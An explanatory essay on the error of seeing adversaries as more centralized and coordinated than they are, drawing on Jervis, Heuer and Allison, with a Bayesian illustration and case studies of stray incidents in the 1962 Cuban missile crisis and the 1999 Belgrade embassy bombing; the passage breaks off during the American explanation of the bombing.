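# Perceiving adversaries as more centralized and coordinated than they are

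## What the error is and when the inference is sound

People in a conflict often believe that their adversary's acts were more centrally planned or coordinated than they were. This is the *unitary-actor error*. A *unitary actor* is a state or other group that an observer treats as if one mind had chosen all its acts. The error occurs when several people on the other side act for their own reasons, some of them badly informed and some against instructions, and the observer mistakes their acts for a single plan. The American political scientist Robert Jervis stated this in 1968 as a hypothesis about states. The question of how coordinated a group's acts were also comes up with allied governments, rival firms and, more recently, fleets of AI agents (programs built on a language model that take actions with tools over many steps).

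*Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) gives the example of a colonial dispute over Samoa that the United States and Germany were trying to settle in the late 1880s. According to Jervis, their agents on the islands behaved provocatively, which sharpened the local conflict and made officials in Washington and Berlin more suspicious of each other. Officials in each capital tended to assume that their own agents were following instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. Each government could then think that its own policy was friendly and that the other was reading hostility into it.

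Jervis spends only a few sentences on Samoa and cites no history of it, so the case is useful as an illustration but weak as evidence. He places it under his Hypothesis 7, which says that people who act to project an image often fail to notice that the action did not turn out as planned. This can happen when an envoy ignores his instructions. Such an act, by part of an organization whose leadership neither ordered nor wanted it, is a *stray act*. The officials in the Samoa case made mistakes about stray acts by the other side's agents and by their own. The second mistake is easy to forget, but a government that knew its own consul had ignored his instructions would at least have had a reason to wonder whether the other consul had done the same.

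The general claim is Hypothesis 9. To an outsider, what others do tends to look "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". Jervis unpacks this into several related habits:

- Observers squeeze too many complex events into one pattern, and hesitate to admit that a particular incident has nothing to do with their theory of the adversary.
- They see others as more united internally than they are, and overestimate how far a coherent policy guides them.
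- They underestimate how much of the other side's policy comes out of internal bargaining, internal misunderstanding and subordinates who don't follow instructions.

In a footnote he adds that Soviet leaders consciously held an extreme version of the first habit and seemed to believe that nothing is accidental.

Jervis attributes the error mostly to a lack of information. Outsiders are unfamiliar with the details of how another state makes policy. They see the finished policy, and the simplest way to explain it is to construct a rational purpose for it. They do this even though they know that the same kind of analysis could not explain their own government's policies. (Graham Allison's models of government, associated with the Cuban missile crisis, cover the bargaining within governments in detail.) Hypothesis 10 adds that a state learns about another mainly from that state's foreign office,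 and so mistakes the foreign office's position for the whole government's. In 1918 the Allies wrongly thought that Japan was ready to act in Siberia without American consent, partly, Jervis writes, because their ambassadors had talked mostly with Foreign Minister Motono, who belonged to the minority in favor of doing so.

Jervis gives his evidence from outside diplomacy in a single footnote. He reports that each side in a labor dispute may tend to believe wrongly that the other is controlled from above, by the international union office or by company headquarters. He also reports that Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each tend to see the other party as more disciplined and united.

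The congressional example reveals an error even if we don't know how united either party was, because the two beliefs contradict each other and at least one group must be wrong. It doesn't show the direction of the mistake. Members might overestimate the other party's discipline, or they might underestimate their own party's because they sit through so many of its quarrels.

Jervis returned to the claim in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976, reissued in 2017 with a long new preface). Chapter 8 replaces "disciplined" in the hypothesis with "planned", which shifts the emphasis from obedience to design and covers the case where everyone obeys but there is no plan. Yuqi (2021), in *preception and misperception in IP*, a set of reading notes in English and Chinese, records two special cases from the chapter. States outside an alliance overrate its unity more than its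 members do, and hostile blocs overrate each other's unity. Yuqi attributes the error to Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest adequate explanation. According to the notes, the misperception misleads the observer, makes policy less effective, and produces an "illusory incompatibility", which presumably means a conflict of aims that exists only in the observer's idea of what the other side wants.

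The idea also reached intelligence analysts. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, republished articles he had written for internal use at the CIA between 1978 and 1986. One chapter, *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect*, extends the claim from governments to "groups of any type" and adds a point about timing. Analysts know that blunders, garbled orders and bureaucratic bargains cause much of what happens, but they seldom have evidence of a particular blunder when it matters, because that evidence comes later, from memoirs and opened archives. An explanation based on a plan can sound complete without such documents.

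### Four kinds of conduct

"Coordinated" can mean several things, and much of the confusion in individual cases comes from conflating them. Several parties can come to act alike, or at the same time, in four broad ways.

Conduct is *commanded* when one authority told the actors to do it. For example, every branch of a supermarket chain raises the price of milk on Monday morning because head office sent out the new price.

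*Agreed conduct* is conduct that the parties settled on by communicating, with no one in command of all of them. For example, six friends arrive at a restaurant at eight because they agreed to by text message.

In *correlated conduct*, the parties have had no contact, but their actions have a common cause. For example, thirty students who have never compared notes hand in the same wrong answer because their textbook has a misprint.

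*Independent conduct*: there was neither contact nor a shared cause. Two strangers at a party drop their glasses within a minute of each other.

An observer who sees only the outcome, such as the prices, the arrivals, or the wrong answers, may be unable to tell coordination from a shared cause. A teacher who finds thirty identical mistakes can reasonably rule out that the students made them independently, but has almost no basis for choosing between cheating and a bad textbook. Distinguishing the two requires other evidence, such as an order, a record of messages, or the misprint in the textbook.

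The error therefore comes in degrees. Someone who mistakes independent acts for commanded ones is wrong about both coordination and leadership. Someone who mistakes an agreement among equals for a chain of command is right that the parties coordinated, but wrong that there is a leader to bargain with or deter. Real cases also mix ordered, coordinated and independent acts. An army may generally act under orders while one of its units does something nobody ordered, and a shared doctrine may lead several units to do the same unordered thing in the same week.

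The bombing of London in the Second World War is a mixed case. Londoners found patterns in where the bombs fell, and used their explanations to decide where to live and when to take shelter. Heuer's CIA chapter reports that a postwar examination found the clusters to be close to a random distribution. The German command presumably intended a pattern, but its purposes changed over time and its crews often missed, so the design people thought they saw was mostly noise. Even when observers are right that an adversary has a central command, they are not justified in reading a purpose into each thing its forces do.

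### How the error feeds a spiral

A *spiral* is escalation in which each side mistakes the other's fearful or accidental acts for aggression and responds aggressively. The unitary-actor error can start a spiral even if neither side's leaders have made a hostile decision, and two of Jervis's other hypotheses explain how the spiral would continue.

Suppose that a local commander on side B, acting without orders, fires on a patrol from side A. A's leaders take the shooting for B's policy, as Hypothesis 9 predicts. Because the act hurt them, they are also apt to think it was meant to, and to explain it by B's motives rather than by anything A had done beforehand (part of Hypothesis 11). So they retaliate. They regard the retaliation as defensive and assume that B's leaders can see this, because people who are not hiding their intentions tend to think that others perceive them accurately (Hypothesis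 12). But B's leaders never ordered the shooting and may not even know that their commander fired first, so they see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack. They are now in the position A's leaders were in, except that the other side's leaders really did order this attack.

Jervis quotes the historian Herbert Butterfield on why this is hard for the people involved to stop. Butterfield says that you know you mean the other party no harm, but you cannot keep in mind that he can't see your intentions and so has no such assurance.

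By the third or fourth round, both governments are deliberately directing hostile acts, and each can cite the other's acts as proof that it was right from the start. *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) points out that this hostility can look like either a result of the first misperception or confirmation that there was no misperception. An analyst can only tell which by choosing a date and asking what was true then. If B's leaders turned hostile after the reprisal, their hostility is weak evidence about whether they ordered the first shot.

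Not every conflict is a spiral, though. If the first act was deliberate aggression, firm resistance to it is not a misunderstanding. Jervis was quite critical of the writers of his day who explained the Cold War as a spiral. He thought they offered few historical cases that their theory explained well, and that most of their argument rested on the assumption, backed by little or no evidence, that the Soviet Union was basically a status-quo power acting out of fear.

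### What one incident is worth as evidence

An observer wants to know whether the adversary's leadership ordered an incident. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it did from three quantities: how likely an order was before the incident (the *prior*), how likely an incident is with an order, and how likely an incident is without one.

P(order | incident) = P(incident | order) × P(order) ÷ [P(incident | order) × P(order) + P(incident | no order) × P(no order)]

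People tend to give the last of the three quantities too little thought. As an illustration, an adversary might have 1,000 units (ships, patrols, border posts), each with a 0.001 chance of committing a stray act on a given day. If the units act independently, the chance that none of them strays that day is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Even at this low rate per unit, then, the chance of at least one stray act that day is about 63%.

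Suppose the prior probability that the leadership ordered a provocation is 5%, and the chance of seeing an incident if it did is 90%. An observer who thinks that stray incidents occur on 1% of days gets 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.0095), or an 83% probability that the leadership ordered this one. An observer who uses 63% gets 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.60), or 7%. The two observers have the same prior and saw the same incident, so they differ only because of their estimates of how often a large organization produces stray incidents. An observer could easily get that estimate wrong by thinking of the reliability of a single unit and forgetting how many units there are.

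The gap widens when incidents repeat. Suppose a second incident follows the next day, and that any order would be in force on both days.

| Assumed chance of a stray incident per day | Belief in an order after one incident | After a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 99.8% |
| 63% | 7% | 10% |

The first observer is now practically certain because of a two-day run of incidents, even though an undirected force of this size would produce such a run about 40% of the time.

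A hostile image of the adversary also raises the prior. With a prior of 50%, the observer who uses 63% ends at 59%. Jervis insists that someone with grounds to believe a state is aggressive is being logical when he suspects its moves. He errs if he then treats the incident as strong new support for the image, because it has raised his estimate by only nine points. Jervis's Hypothesis 14 describes this error. People overlook that evidence which fits their theory may fit other theories as well. Before the German attack on Norway, the British and the Norwegians detected German ships heading that way. They expected an attempt to break out into the Atlantic and took the ships' course as confirmation. The course fitted an invasion equally well up to that point, so it should not have shifted their belief toward either explanation.

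Simultaneous incidents can justify inferring a common origin. Suppose that five units act on one day. If stray acts occur independently at the same rate as before, the chance of five or more in a day is about 0.4%. If an order would produce that many with a probability of 90%, the probability of an order rises from the 5% prior to 93%. But this calculation compares an order only with independent acts. The incidents are strong evidence against independence, but much weaker evidence for an order, because they could have another shared cause. If, for example, a new alert rule that makes every crew jumpier could set off five incidents on one day in ten without any order, the probability of an order drops to about 31%.

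The right response depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do, as well as on the probability of an attack. Jervis makes this point about a related claim, Hypothesis 8, that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. He argues that correcting for this tendency would not necessarily improve their decisions, because an unnecessary round of tension may do much less harm than trusting an aggressor. A commander who puts the chance of an ordered attack at 7% may therefore be right to raise the alert. But the other side can see the alert and may take it for the first move of a plan.

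An inference can also be sound and still turn out false. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, distinguishes whether a perception was accurate, judged by what later came to light, from whether it was reasonable given the information available at the time. Robert Vansittart, a senior British official, read Hitler's intentions correctly soon after 1933, but Jervis doubts that he reasoned any better than the colleagues who got them wrong. In the example above, the careful observer who says 7% will sometimes face an incident that the leadership did order. The unitary-actor error is an inaccurate belief about what happened, and whether anyone deserves blame for it depends on whether the belief was reasonable at the time.

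### The missing base rate and the opposite error

The main objection to Hypothesis 9 is that Jervis collected examples of the error without counting how often observers saw a central plan and were right. If governments mistook stray acts for policy forty times, their error rate would be 80% if they had inferred a central plan fifty times, but only 4% if they had done so a thousand times. Jervis also gives no tally for the neighboring hypothesis, that statesmen exaggerate hostility more often than they overlook it. He supports it by saying that there "seem to be more cases" of exaggeration.

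The sample of cases is also biased. Historians and political scientists are drawn to conflict more than to peaceful dealings, as Jervis conceded in 1988, so little is known about how accurate perceptions are when relations go well. When a foreign ministry correctly dismisses a border incident, there is almost nothing to write about. Nor can a single case show whether an analyst's judgments are well calibrated. An analyst who says a provocation was 90 percent likely to be deliberate may be perfectly calibrated even if it turns out to be an accident. Checking would take a large number of similar judgments, and political situations rarely repeat. Laboratory experiments can supply the repetitions, but under conditions that differ from those in real governments.

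The hypothesis is therefore best treated as a claim about a mechanism whose frequency has not been measured. There are fairly good reasons to expect the mechanism to operate, since outsiders see less of a group's quarrels and muddles than insiders do. But the collected examples cannot show how often this leads outsiders to a false conclusion, or whether they overestimate centralization and coordination more than they underestimate them.

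The *opposite error* is to take ordered or coordinated acts for accidents, rogue acts or coincidence. An observer who has learned about the unitary-actor error is presumably more likely to make this one, and an adversary can exploit that. If everyone knows that a force of 1,000 units produces stray incidents on most days, its leaders can order an incident, pass it off as another stray one and express regret. Apparent disorder can also be planned. Jervis mentions that the German and Japanese governments sometimes deliberately misinformed their own ambassadors to better deceive their enemies. A foreign official who noticed that the ambassador's assurances did not match events, and blamed poor coordination in Berlin or Tokyo, would have mistaken deliberate deception for disorder. According to Heuer's CIA chapter, intelligence analysts see more hard evidence of real plots and coups than most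 people do.

A case of misreading supports Hypothesis 9 only if the same test could have revealed the opposite error. Such a test requires separate evidence of what the leadership ordered and what the observer believed at the time. The observer's beliefs are often hard to establish because officials' statements may reflect what they wanted others to think they believed. What the leadership intended can be even harder to establish. Jervis warns that a state's intentions may be impossible to determine even after the fact, with all the relevant records open.

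## Stray incidents in the Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is one of the few cases with separate evidence of what leaders ordered and what the other side believed. President John F. Kennedy secretly taped his advisers as they argued about Soviet moves, and Russian archives have since released some of the orders Moscow sent to its troops in Cuba. The crisis began when American planes photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles on the island. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. By Saturday 27 October the two governments were trading offers by letter, and American forces were preparing to bomb and invade Cuba.

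### Who shot down Major Anderson

Late that Saturday morning, Washington time, Soviet troops shot down a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, over eastern Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Khrushchev had not ordered the attack. General Leonid Garbuz, deputy commander of Soviet forces on the island, took part in the decision at headquarters near Havana and gave an account of it, which the National Security Archive (2008), a research institute in Washington, posted.

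Anderson had been over Cuba for more than an hour and had just passed the American naval base at Guantánamo. A Soviet unit had recently moved nuclear cruise missiles to within 15 miles of the base. When Anderson turned back towards Florida, Garbuz argued that his film must not reach the Pentagon. According to the writer Christopher Klein, only the overall commander, General Issa Pliyev, had the authority to order a launch. General Stepan Grechko, who commanded the air defenses, tried several times to reach Pliyev but couldn't find him, and there was no time to contact Moscow. Grechko and Garbuz knew that Pliyev had asked the defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, more than once for permission to shoot down spy planes, and that Malinovsky had never answered. Grechko thought briefly, then said they would take the responsibility themselves.

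The two generals were also under pressure. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes regimental commanders repeatedly demanding that the divisional command post let them fire. The evening before, Fidel Castro, who expected an American attack, had persuaded the Soviet generals to switch on their air-defense radars.

The messages from Moscow fit Garbuz's account, though it deserves some suspicion because he was explaining his own part in a dangerous decision. The next morning Malinovsky (1962), in *Note, R. Malinovsky to Comrade N.S. Khruschev*, told Khrushchev which regiment had fired and that the aim was to keep the photographs from the Americans, but not who had given the order. That afternoon Malinovsky (1962), in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, which used code names for himself and Pliyev, complained that Pliyev had been "too hasty", because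 an agreement to avert an attack on Cuba was emerging. In another telegram two and a half hours later, Malinovsky referred to an order not to use the S-75, the type of missile that hit Anderson, and also grounded the fighter planes.

The shootdown was therefore a stray act, but Moscow had not clearly ruled it out. On the afternoon of the 27th Malinovsky categorically forbade Pliyev to use nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow. Moscow had still not answered Pliyev's question about spy planes when Grechko's men fired at Anderson less than two hours later. The rebuke was also mild, as Raymond Garthoff observes in a note to his translation of the morning report, *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962). Malinovsky objected to the timing but did not accuse the officers of exceeding their authority.

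Khrushchev himself may not have known at first who had fired. On 28 October Khrushchev (1962), in *Letter from Khrushchev to Fidel Castro*, told Castro that "you shot down one such plane yesterday". Castro (1962), in *Letter from Fidel Castro to Khrushchev*, replied that he had ordered the Cuban artillery to open fire, but referred Khrushchev to the Soviet command for an account of how the plane came down. Khrushchev may not yet have read Malinovsky's report, or he may have been using "you" loosely for everyone defending the island.

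### What the White House made of it

*October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987) contains an abridged transcript of that day's tapes of discussions among members of the ExComm, the group of officials who advised Kennedy through the crisis. McGeorge Bundy, who transcribed the tapes, had been Kennedy's national security adviser and was one of the speakers.

Kennedy's advisers started Saturday puzzled by two letters from Khrushchev. In the first, which was private and rather vague, he proposed to withdraw the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. In the second, which he made public that morning before the Americans had answered the first, he also wanted the United States to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Bundy guessed that there had been "an overruling in Moscow". Llewellyn Thompson, the group's Soviet specialist, said that Khrushchev had written the first letter himself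 and sent it without clearances, which fitted the idea that tougher colleagues had then stepped in. Another participant suggested that Moscow was deliberately negotiating both in private and in public.

The American columnist Walter Lippmann and the Austrian foreign minister, Bruno Kreisky, had both just proposed trading the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey. Thompson also suggested that Khrushchev might have taken these proposals as hints from Washington. If so, Khrushchev too was making the unitary-actor error, since neither man was speaking for Kennedy.

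In 1987 Blight still called the link between the letters a mystery. Soviet records that came out later suggest that nobody overruled Khrushchev. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, in *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), describe him increasing his demands himself after he came to doubt that an American invasion was imminent. Lyndon Johnson, the vice president, had come close to this explanation when he asked whether Khrushchev was trying to see if the Americans would give more. Bundy made the opposite error when he guessed that a struggle among subordinates explained Khrushchev's own change of mind.

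But the same people explained the shootdown as a deliberate Soviet decision. When the news came in late that afternoon, Kennedy called it "much of an escalation by them" and asked how to square Khrushchev's private letter with "the change of orders". John McCone, the director of the CIA, spoke of "a new order" in defiance of Khrushchev's public statement. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the Soviets felt they had to respond now. Only the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said plainly that the pattern had changed and that he didn't know why. By evening Thompson had explained the letter and the missile as parts of one strategy, in which the Soviets had "upped the price, and they've upped the action".

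U. Alexis Johnson of the State Department gave the most explicit argument. He said an undisciplined Cuban anti-aircraft crew might fire on its own, but a Russian crew firing a surface-to-air missile was "not any accident". He was right that the shot was deliberate. Grechko's men fired through a chain of command that ran from Havana to Camagüey to the battery near Banes. But a deliberate shot isn't necessarily the policy of the top leadership, and nobody in the published excerpts raises the possibility that Soviet generals in Cuba had decided for themselves. The vice president came closest when, worrying about flares on night flights, he imagined "some crazy Russian captain" pulling a trigger.

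The advisers' belief was false, but it was reasonable that afternoon. The Soviets controlled the antiaircraft missiles and had never fired one at a plane over Cuba. American intelligence had detected the radars coming on, which helped identify the battery but not who had ordered it to fire. The harsher letter, Cuban gunfire at low-flying planes, and the downing of the U-2 had also come within hours of each other.

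In fact, Khrushchev decided to send the letter, Castro ordered the gunfire, and two Soviet generals decided to fire the missile. The gunfire and the missile were connected by Castro's fear of an imminent attack, which led him both to order his artillery to fire and to plead for the Soviet radars to be switched on. The ExComm was therefore right to suspect a connection among the incidents but misidentified it.

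### Why Kennedy did not strike back

At first Kennedy talked as if a reprisal were certain, and asked only whether to announce it beforehand. McNamara wanted to destroy the missile battery the next morning. Before the ExComm discussed the shootdown, the Joint Chiefs had already been pressing for a larger attack. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*, the air force and navy representatives wanted a large air strike on Sunday, or Monday at the latest, unless there was proof that the Soviets were dismantling the missiles, and the army and marine chiefs agreed.

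By nine that evening Kennedy had decided to wait. The transcript gives several reasons:

- Destroying one battery would not protect the next pilot from all the others, so a small reprisal made little military sense to him. He preferred to do nothing for a day or to strike all the batteries together.
- He had just answered Khrushchev's first letter and wanted to see the reply. (The ExComm had settled on this answer, which accepted the private offer and left Turkey out, before it heard about the U-2.)
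- He expected an attack on Cuba to bring a Soviet move against Turkey or Berlin, and the NATO allies had no idea how close that was.

According to notes in the CIA's files, Kennedy had already accepted the risk to some low-level flights at an earlier meeting and decided not to respond if he lost a plane, although the Joint Chiefs wanted an immediate total blockade if that happened.

Kennedy could have held all of these reasons even if he had been certain that Khrushchev personally approved the shot. A day's delay would also do about the same harm whether the incident was policy or a stray act. His restraint is therefore poor evidence that he had avoided the unitary-actor error, even though it protected him from the consequences of making it.

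The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) shows that Kennedy's plan for the next day was to attack the missile batteries if anyone fired on American planes again. But Castro had mobilized fifty anti-aircraft batteries and told them to shoot. More gunfire on Sunday was likely whatever Moscow wanted, so a second incident would have been weak evidence of Khrushchev's intentions, as in the earlier Bayes calculation. Kennedy would have bombed Soviet crews partly because of Castro's order. Before that could happen, Khrushchev announced on Sunday that he would withdraw the missiles, and Castro told his gunners to hold their fire while the talks lasted.

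### Stray incidents on the American side

According to HistoryNet, another U-2 entered Soviet airspace at 11:59 a.m. on the same Saturday, over the Chukotka Peninsula, across the Bering Strait from Alaska. Nobody had ordered it there. Its pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, had lost his way while returning from the North Pole, where he had been collecting air samples to detect Soviet nuclear tests. Soviet MiG fighters chased him. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran both the flight and the American nuclear bomber force, took 90 minutes to tell Washington that the plane was missing, according to ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*. Kennedy laughed and said that there is always somebody "who doesn't get the word". McNamara canceled air-sampling flights worldwide.

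A few hours later Kennedy asked about a Soviet "change of orders". He knew from long experience that his own forces made mistakes, and he had been told the facts about Maultsby, but he knew only what the Soviets had done. Jervis thought this difference in information caused the misperception described in Hypothesis 9.

Khrushchev was more careful about Maultsby than Kennedy's advisers were about Anderson. Khrushchev (1962), in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*, asked whether the flight was a provocation and left the question open. He worried that his own side could easily mistake an intruding plane for a nuclear bomber while everything was at combat readiness, and that this might push it to "a fateful step". He also recalled an American U-2 that had crossed the Soviet border near Sakhalin that August. Washington had blamed the weather. Khrushchev agreed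 that the weather had been bad, but argued that it could not have carried the plane across if the Pentagon had not ordered planes to fly near the border.

That is a good argument that leaders who order risky flights bear responsibility for some of the accidents that follow, even if they intended none of them. It doesn't show that anyone at the Pentagon wanted the plane over Sakhalin, but Khrushchev went from the first claim to something close to the second when he wrote that the violations happened "with the knowledge of the Pentagon".

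Kennedy (1962), in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, explained the Chukotka flight the same day. He gave the route and said that the plane carried no weapons or cameras and that the pilot had called for help on an open radio channel. Soviet listeners could have checked his account of the radio call against their own recordings.

In his letter to Castro, Khrushchev wrote that reckless men in the Pentagon were organizing provocative flights to wreck the agreement with Kennedy. But Kennedy himself had approved reconnaissance over Cuba, and his government had announced it. If Khrushchev believed what he wrote, he made the opposite error of seeing too little central control, because he took a president's policy for the work of insubordinate generals. The Americans had given him some reason to think so. Dobrynin (1962), the Soviet ambassador,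 reported in *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* that Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told him on Saturday night that the military was demanding that the president answer fire with fire. Khrushchev also had a motive to exaggerate, since Castro was more likely to hold his fire if he thought that shooting would please the Pentagon.

Another American incident could have caused trouble but apparently didn't. On 26 October the Air Force test-fired an Atlas intercontinental missile over the Pacific from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The political scientist Scott Sagan describes the launch in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The Air Force had scheduled the test before the crisis and went ahead with it, although by then it had put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the same base. Senior officials in Washington seem not to have thought about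 the test. There is no good evidence that anyone in Moscow noticed it, so the case shows a routine continuing without supervision, but not how the Soviets would have interpreted it.

The other incident happened on 24 October, when SAC went to DEFCON 2, the alert level just below nuclear war. Its commander, General Thomas Power, addressed his units by radio in plain English, which Soviet listeners could hear. He urged them to stay calm and to check with headquarters if they were unsure what to do. According to Sagan, Washington had ordered the alert, and Power decided on his own to broadcast the uncoded message. Some less precise accounts treat the whole alert as Power's own initiative. A Soviet analyst would have been right to see the heightened readiness as American policy, but wrong to think that Kennedy had arranged for Moscow to overhear the message.

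### Allison's three models

The political scientist Graham Allison used the crisis to argue that analysts rely on a model to explain foreign policy, usually without noticing which one. He set out three models in a 1969 article and in his 1971 book *Essence of Decision*.

Model I treats a government as a rational decision-maker that compares its options and picks the one that best serves its goals. Explaining an act therefore means finding the goal it served. On this view, the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba because it had few that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and basing them in Cuba was a cheap way to bring more within range.

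In Model II a government is a collection of organizations that follow their own routines. Leaders can start or stop a routine, but they seldom design what it produces. In Allison's best example, Soviet crews laid out the missile sites as they did at home and at first hardly camouflaged them, which made them easy to recognize from the air. That would be a strange choice for a government planning a secret deployment, but the crews were building what their manuals described.

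In Model III, government action results from bargaining among officials who hold different jobs, know different things and want different outcomes. The result may be a compromise that none of them would have chosen alone. Allison explained the American blockade partly as the result of an argument between advocates of an air strike and people who wanted a slower response.

The unitary-actor error amounts to using Model I, which treats a government as a single rational actor, to explain an act that resulted from organizational routines or internal bargaining. The shootdown of Anderson's U-2 is a useful test because we now know roughly what happened.

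Thompson's theory that the Soviets had raised both their demands and the pressure is a Model I explanation. It predicts that Moscow ordered the shootdown and didn't complain afterwards, and the evidence points against both. Model I does much better if the decision-maker is Grechko instead of the Soviet state. He wanted to keep the film from the Pentagon, had a few minutes to act, and could stop it only by firing. His reasoning was rational enough, but he was several levels below the leaders whose reasoning the ExComm was trying to work out.

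Model II explains why the battery was ready. The radars were on, the regiments had trained to shoot at intruders, and the same type of missile had brought down an American U-2 over Russia in 1960. But Model II alone would lead us to expect that the battery would not fire, because the rule was that Pliyev had to approve, and Grechko broke it.

Model III accounts for the disputes behind the decision: Pliyev's requests and Malinovsky's silence, Castro's lobbying, and the demands from the regiments. It fits fairly well, although Allison mainly had senior officials in a capital in mind, and most of this bargaining took place in Cuba. There is no sign that anyone in Moscow successfully argued for shooting down a plane that day.

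### The critics

In *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond criticized how Allison built all three of his models. They argued that the rational actor in Model I is too simple because it pays little attention to how the other side will respond. They also found the organizations in Model II too simple, because simple rules can combine into complicated behavior and organizations exist partly because they let people solve problems that no individual could. They argued that Model III includes so many players, interests and channels that an analyst can use it to explain almost any outcome but predict very few.

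The first objection matters for the shootdown. A government that shoots down a plane to frighten its opponent wants the opponent to understand the threat. Yet in his public letter of 28 October, Khrushchev warned Kennedy about flights over Cuba without mentioning that Soviet troops had shot down a plane there the day before. An analyst using a better version of Model I would have taken this omission as a reason to doubt that the shootdown was a signal, though the letter came too late for the ExComm's Saturday meeting. The complaint about Model III applies to Bundy's theory that hardliners had overruled Khrushchev, because almost any pair of inconsistent letters would have supported that theory.

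David Welch made a more empirical attack in *The Organizational Process and Bureaucratic Politics Paradigms* (1992). He reviewed the record of the crisis and found that leaders had often interrupted or overridden routines, and that officials' jobs did not reliably predict their opinions. The tapes support the second finding. The secretary of defense kept warning of the dangers of escalation. George Ball, the number two at the State Department, was ready to trade away the Turkish missiles and said that if NATO couldn't survive it, "it isn't that good to us". McCone of the CIA wanted to trade them immediately while also threatening Khrushchev. Only the Joint Chiefs behaved much as Model III would predict, pressing for an air strike and an invasion.

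Allison answered some of this criticism in a second edition of *Essence of Decision* (1999), written with the historian Philip Zelikow. They broadened Model I to cover strategic interaction and gave more credit to what organizations can do. One can also defend Model II by limiting it to events that senior officials weren't watching. Welch's evidence is mostly about choices that leaders made, and routines did matter less in those choices than Allison had claimed. But no senior official was paying attention to the Vandenberg launch or Maultsby's flight, and in both cases a routine continued because nobody thought to stop it. Model III is harder to defend in this way. It works reasonably well as a checklist of questions about who wanted what, but a case that happens to fit the checklist doesn't confirm it.

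### How well the leaders read each other

The American reading of the shootdown is a good example of the unitary-actor error because separate evidence shows what the advisers believed and, less conclusively, what Moscow had ordered. But two other misreadings from the same weekend assumed too little unity: Bundy's theory that Khrushchev had been overruled, and Khrushchev's story, if he meant it, about a Pentagon out of control. The crisis therefore shows no clear tendency to see too much unity. People seem to have reached for whichever explanation made a surprising act easier to understand, such as an order to explain a sudden shot or a coup to explain a sudden change of terms.

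Both governments did more to restrain their own forces than to correct their beliefs about each other. McNamara stopped the sampling flights, Malinovsky grounded his fighters and barred the use of S-75s, and Castro ordered his gunners to stop firing. None of these steps required understanding the other side. They mattered because each removed a possible source of further stray acts that the other government would have had to interpret. Kennedy told Khrushchev on 28 October that events had been approaching the point where they "could have become unmanageable".

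The misreading did little harm, but mostly because Khrushchev gave way before Monday. Thompson had recommended destroying a missile battery because it would kill some Russians and make Moscow take notice. If Kennedy had followed that advice, he could have set off an escalation over a shot that Khrushchev hadn't ordered.

### The hotline

In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, a pair of teletype links that opened at the end of August. They wanted it because messages between them had been slow during the crisis. Khrushchev's first letter reached the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 on Friday afternoon, according to the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), and the last part did not arrive in Washington until nearly twelve hours later. By Sunday Khrushchev was broadcasting his replies on the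 radio to save time, and Kennedy answered one before he had received the official text.

A hotline lets a leader disown an act before the other side responds. But a leader who ordered an attack can use the same line to deny it, so a denial alone doesn't show whether he ordered it. A leader can support his denial by giving details the other side can check, as Kennedy did with Maultsby's radio call, or by promising something visible, such as keeping his planes on the ground.

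An honest leader may also not know the answer. Suppose the hotline had existed on 27 October and Kennedy had used it as soon as he heard about Anderson, to ask whether Khrushchev had ordered the shot. It was then close to midnight in Moscow. Malinovsky's written report to Khrushchev is timed 10:45 the next morning and does not identify who gave the order.

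## The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999

Even when a government investigates a stray act and explains it in detail, the other side may not believe it. The United States ran into this problem after 7 May 1999, when an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. NATO was bombing Yugoslavia to make President Slobodan Milošević end his repression in Kosovo, and China opposed the campaign. Around midnight the plane dropped five 2,000-pound bombs, guided by satellite to their coordinates. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists, Shao Yunhuan, Xu Xinghu and Zhu Ying, and injured about twenty other people.

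The next day Defense Secretary William Cohen and CIA Director George Tenet called the bombing an error in *U.S. Deeply Regrets Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (1999). On 10 May Cohen blamed "an outdated map" (U.S. Department of Defense, *Cohen Briefing on Chinese Embassy Bombing*). That same day China's foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, demanded a public apology, a full investigation, a detailed report and severe punishment for the perpetrators.

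### The American explanation

Thomas Pickering, an under secretary of state, gave a much fuller explanation in Beijing on 17 June. He said that the intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which helped equip the Yugoslav military (Pickering 1999, *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*). American intelligence had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates, and the targeting staff used three maps, none of which marked the building.

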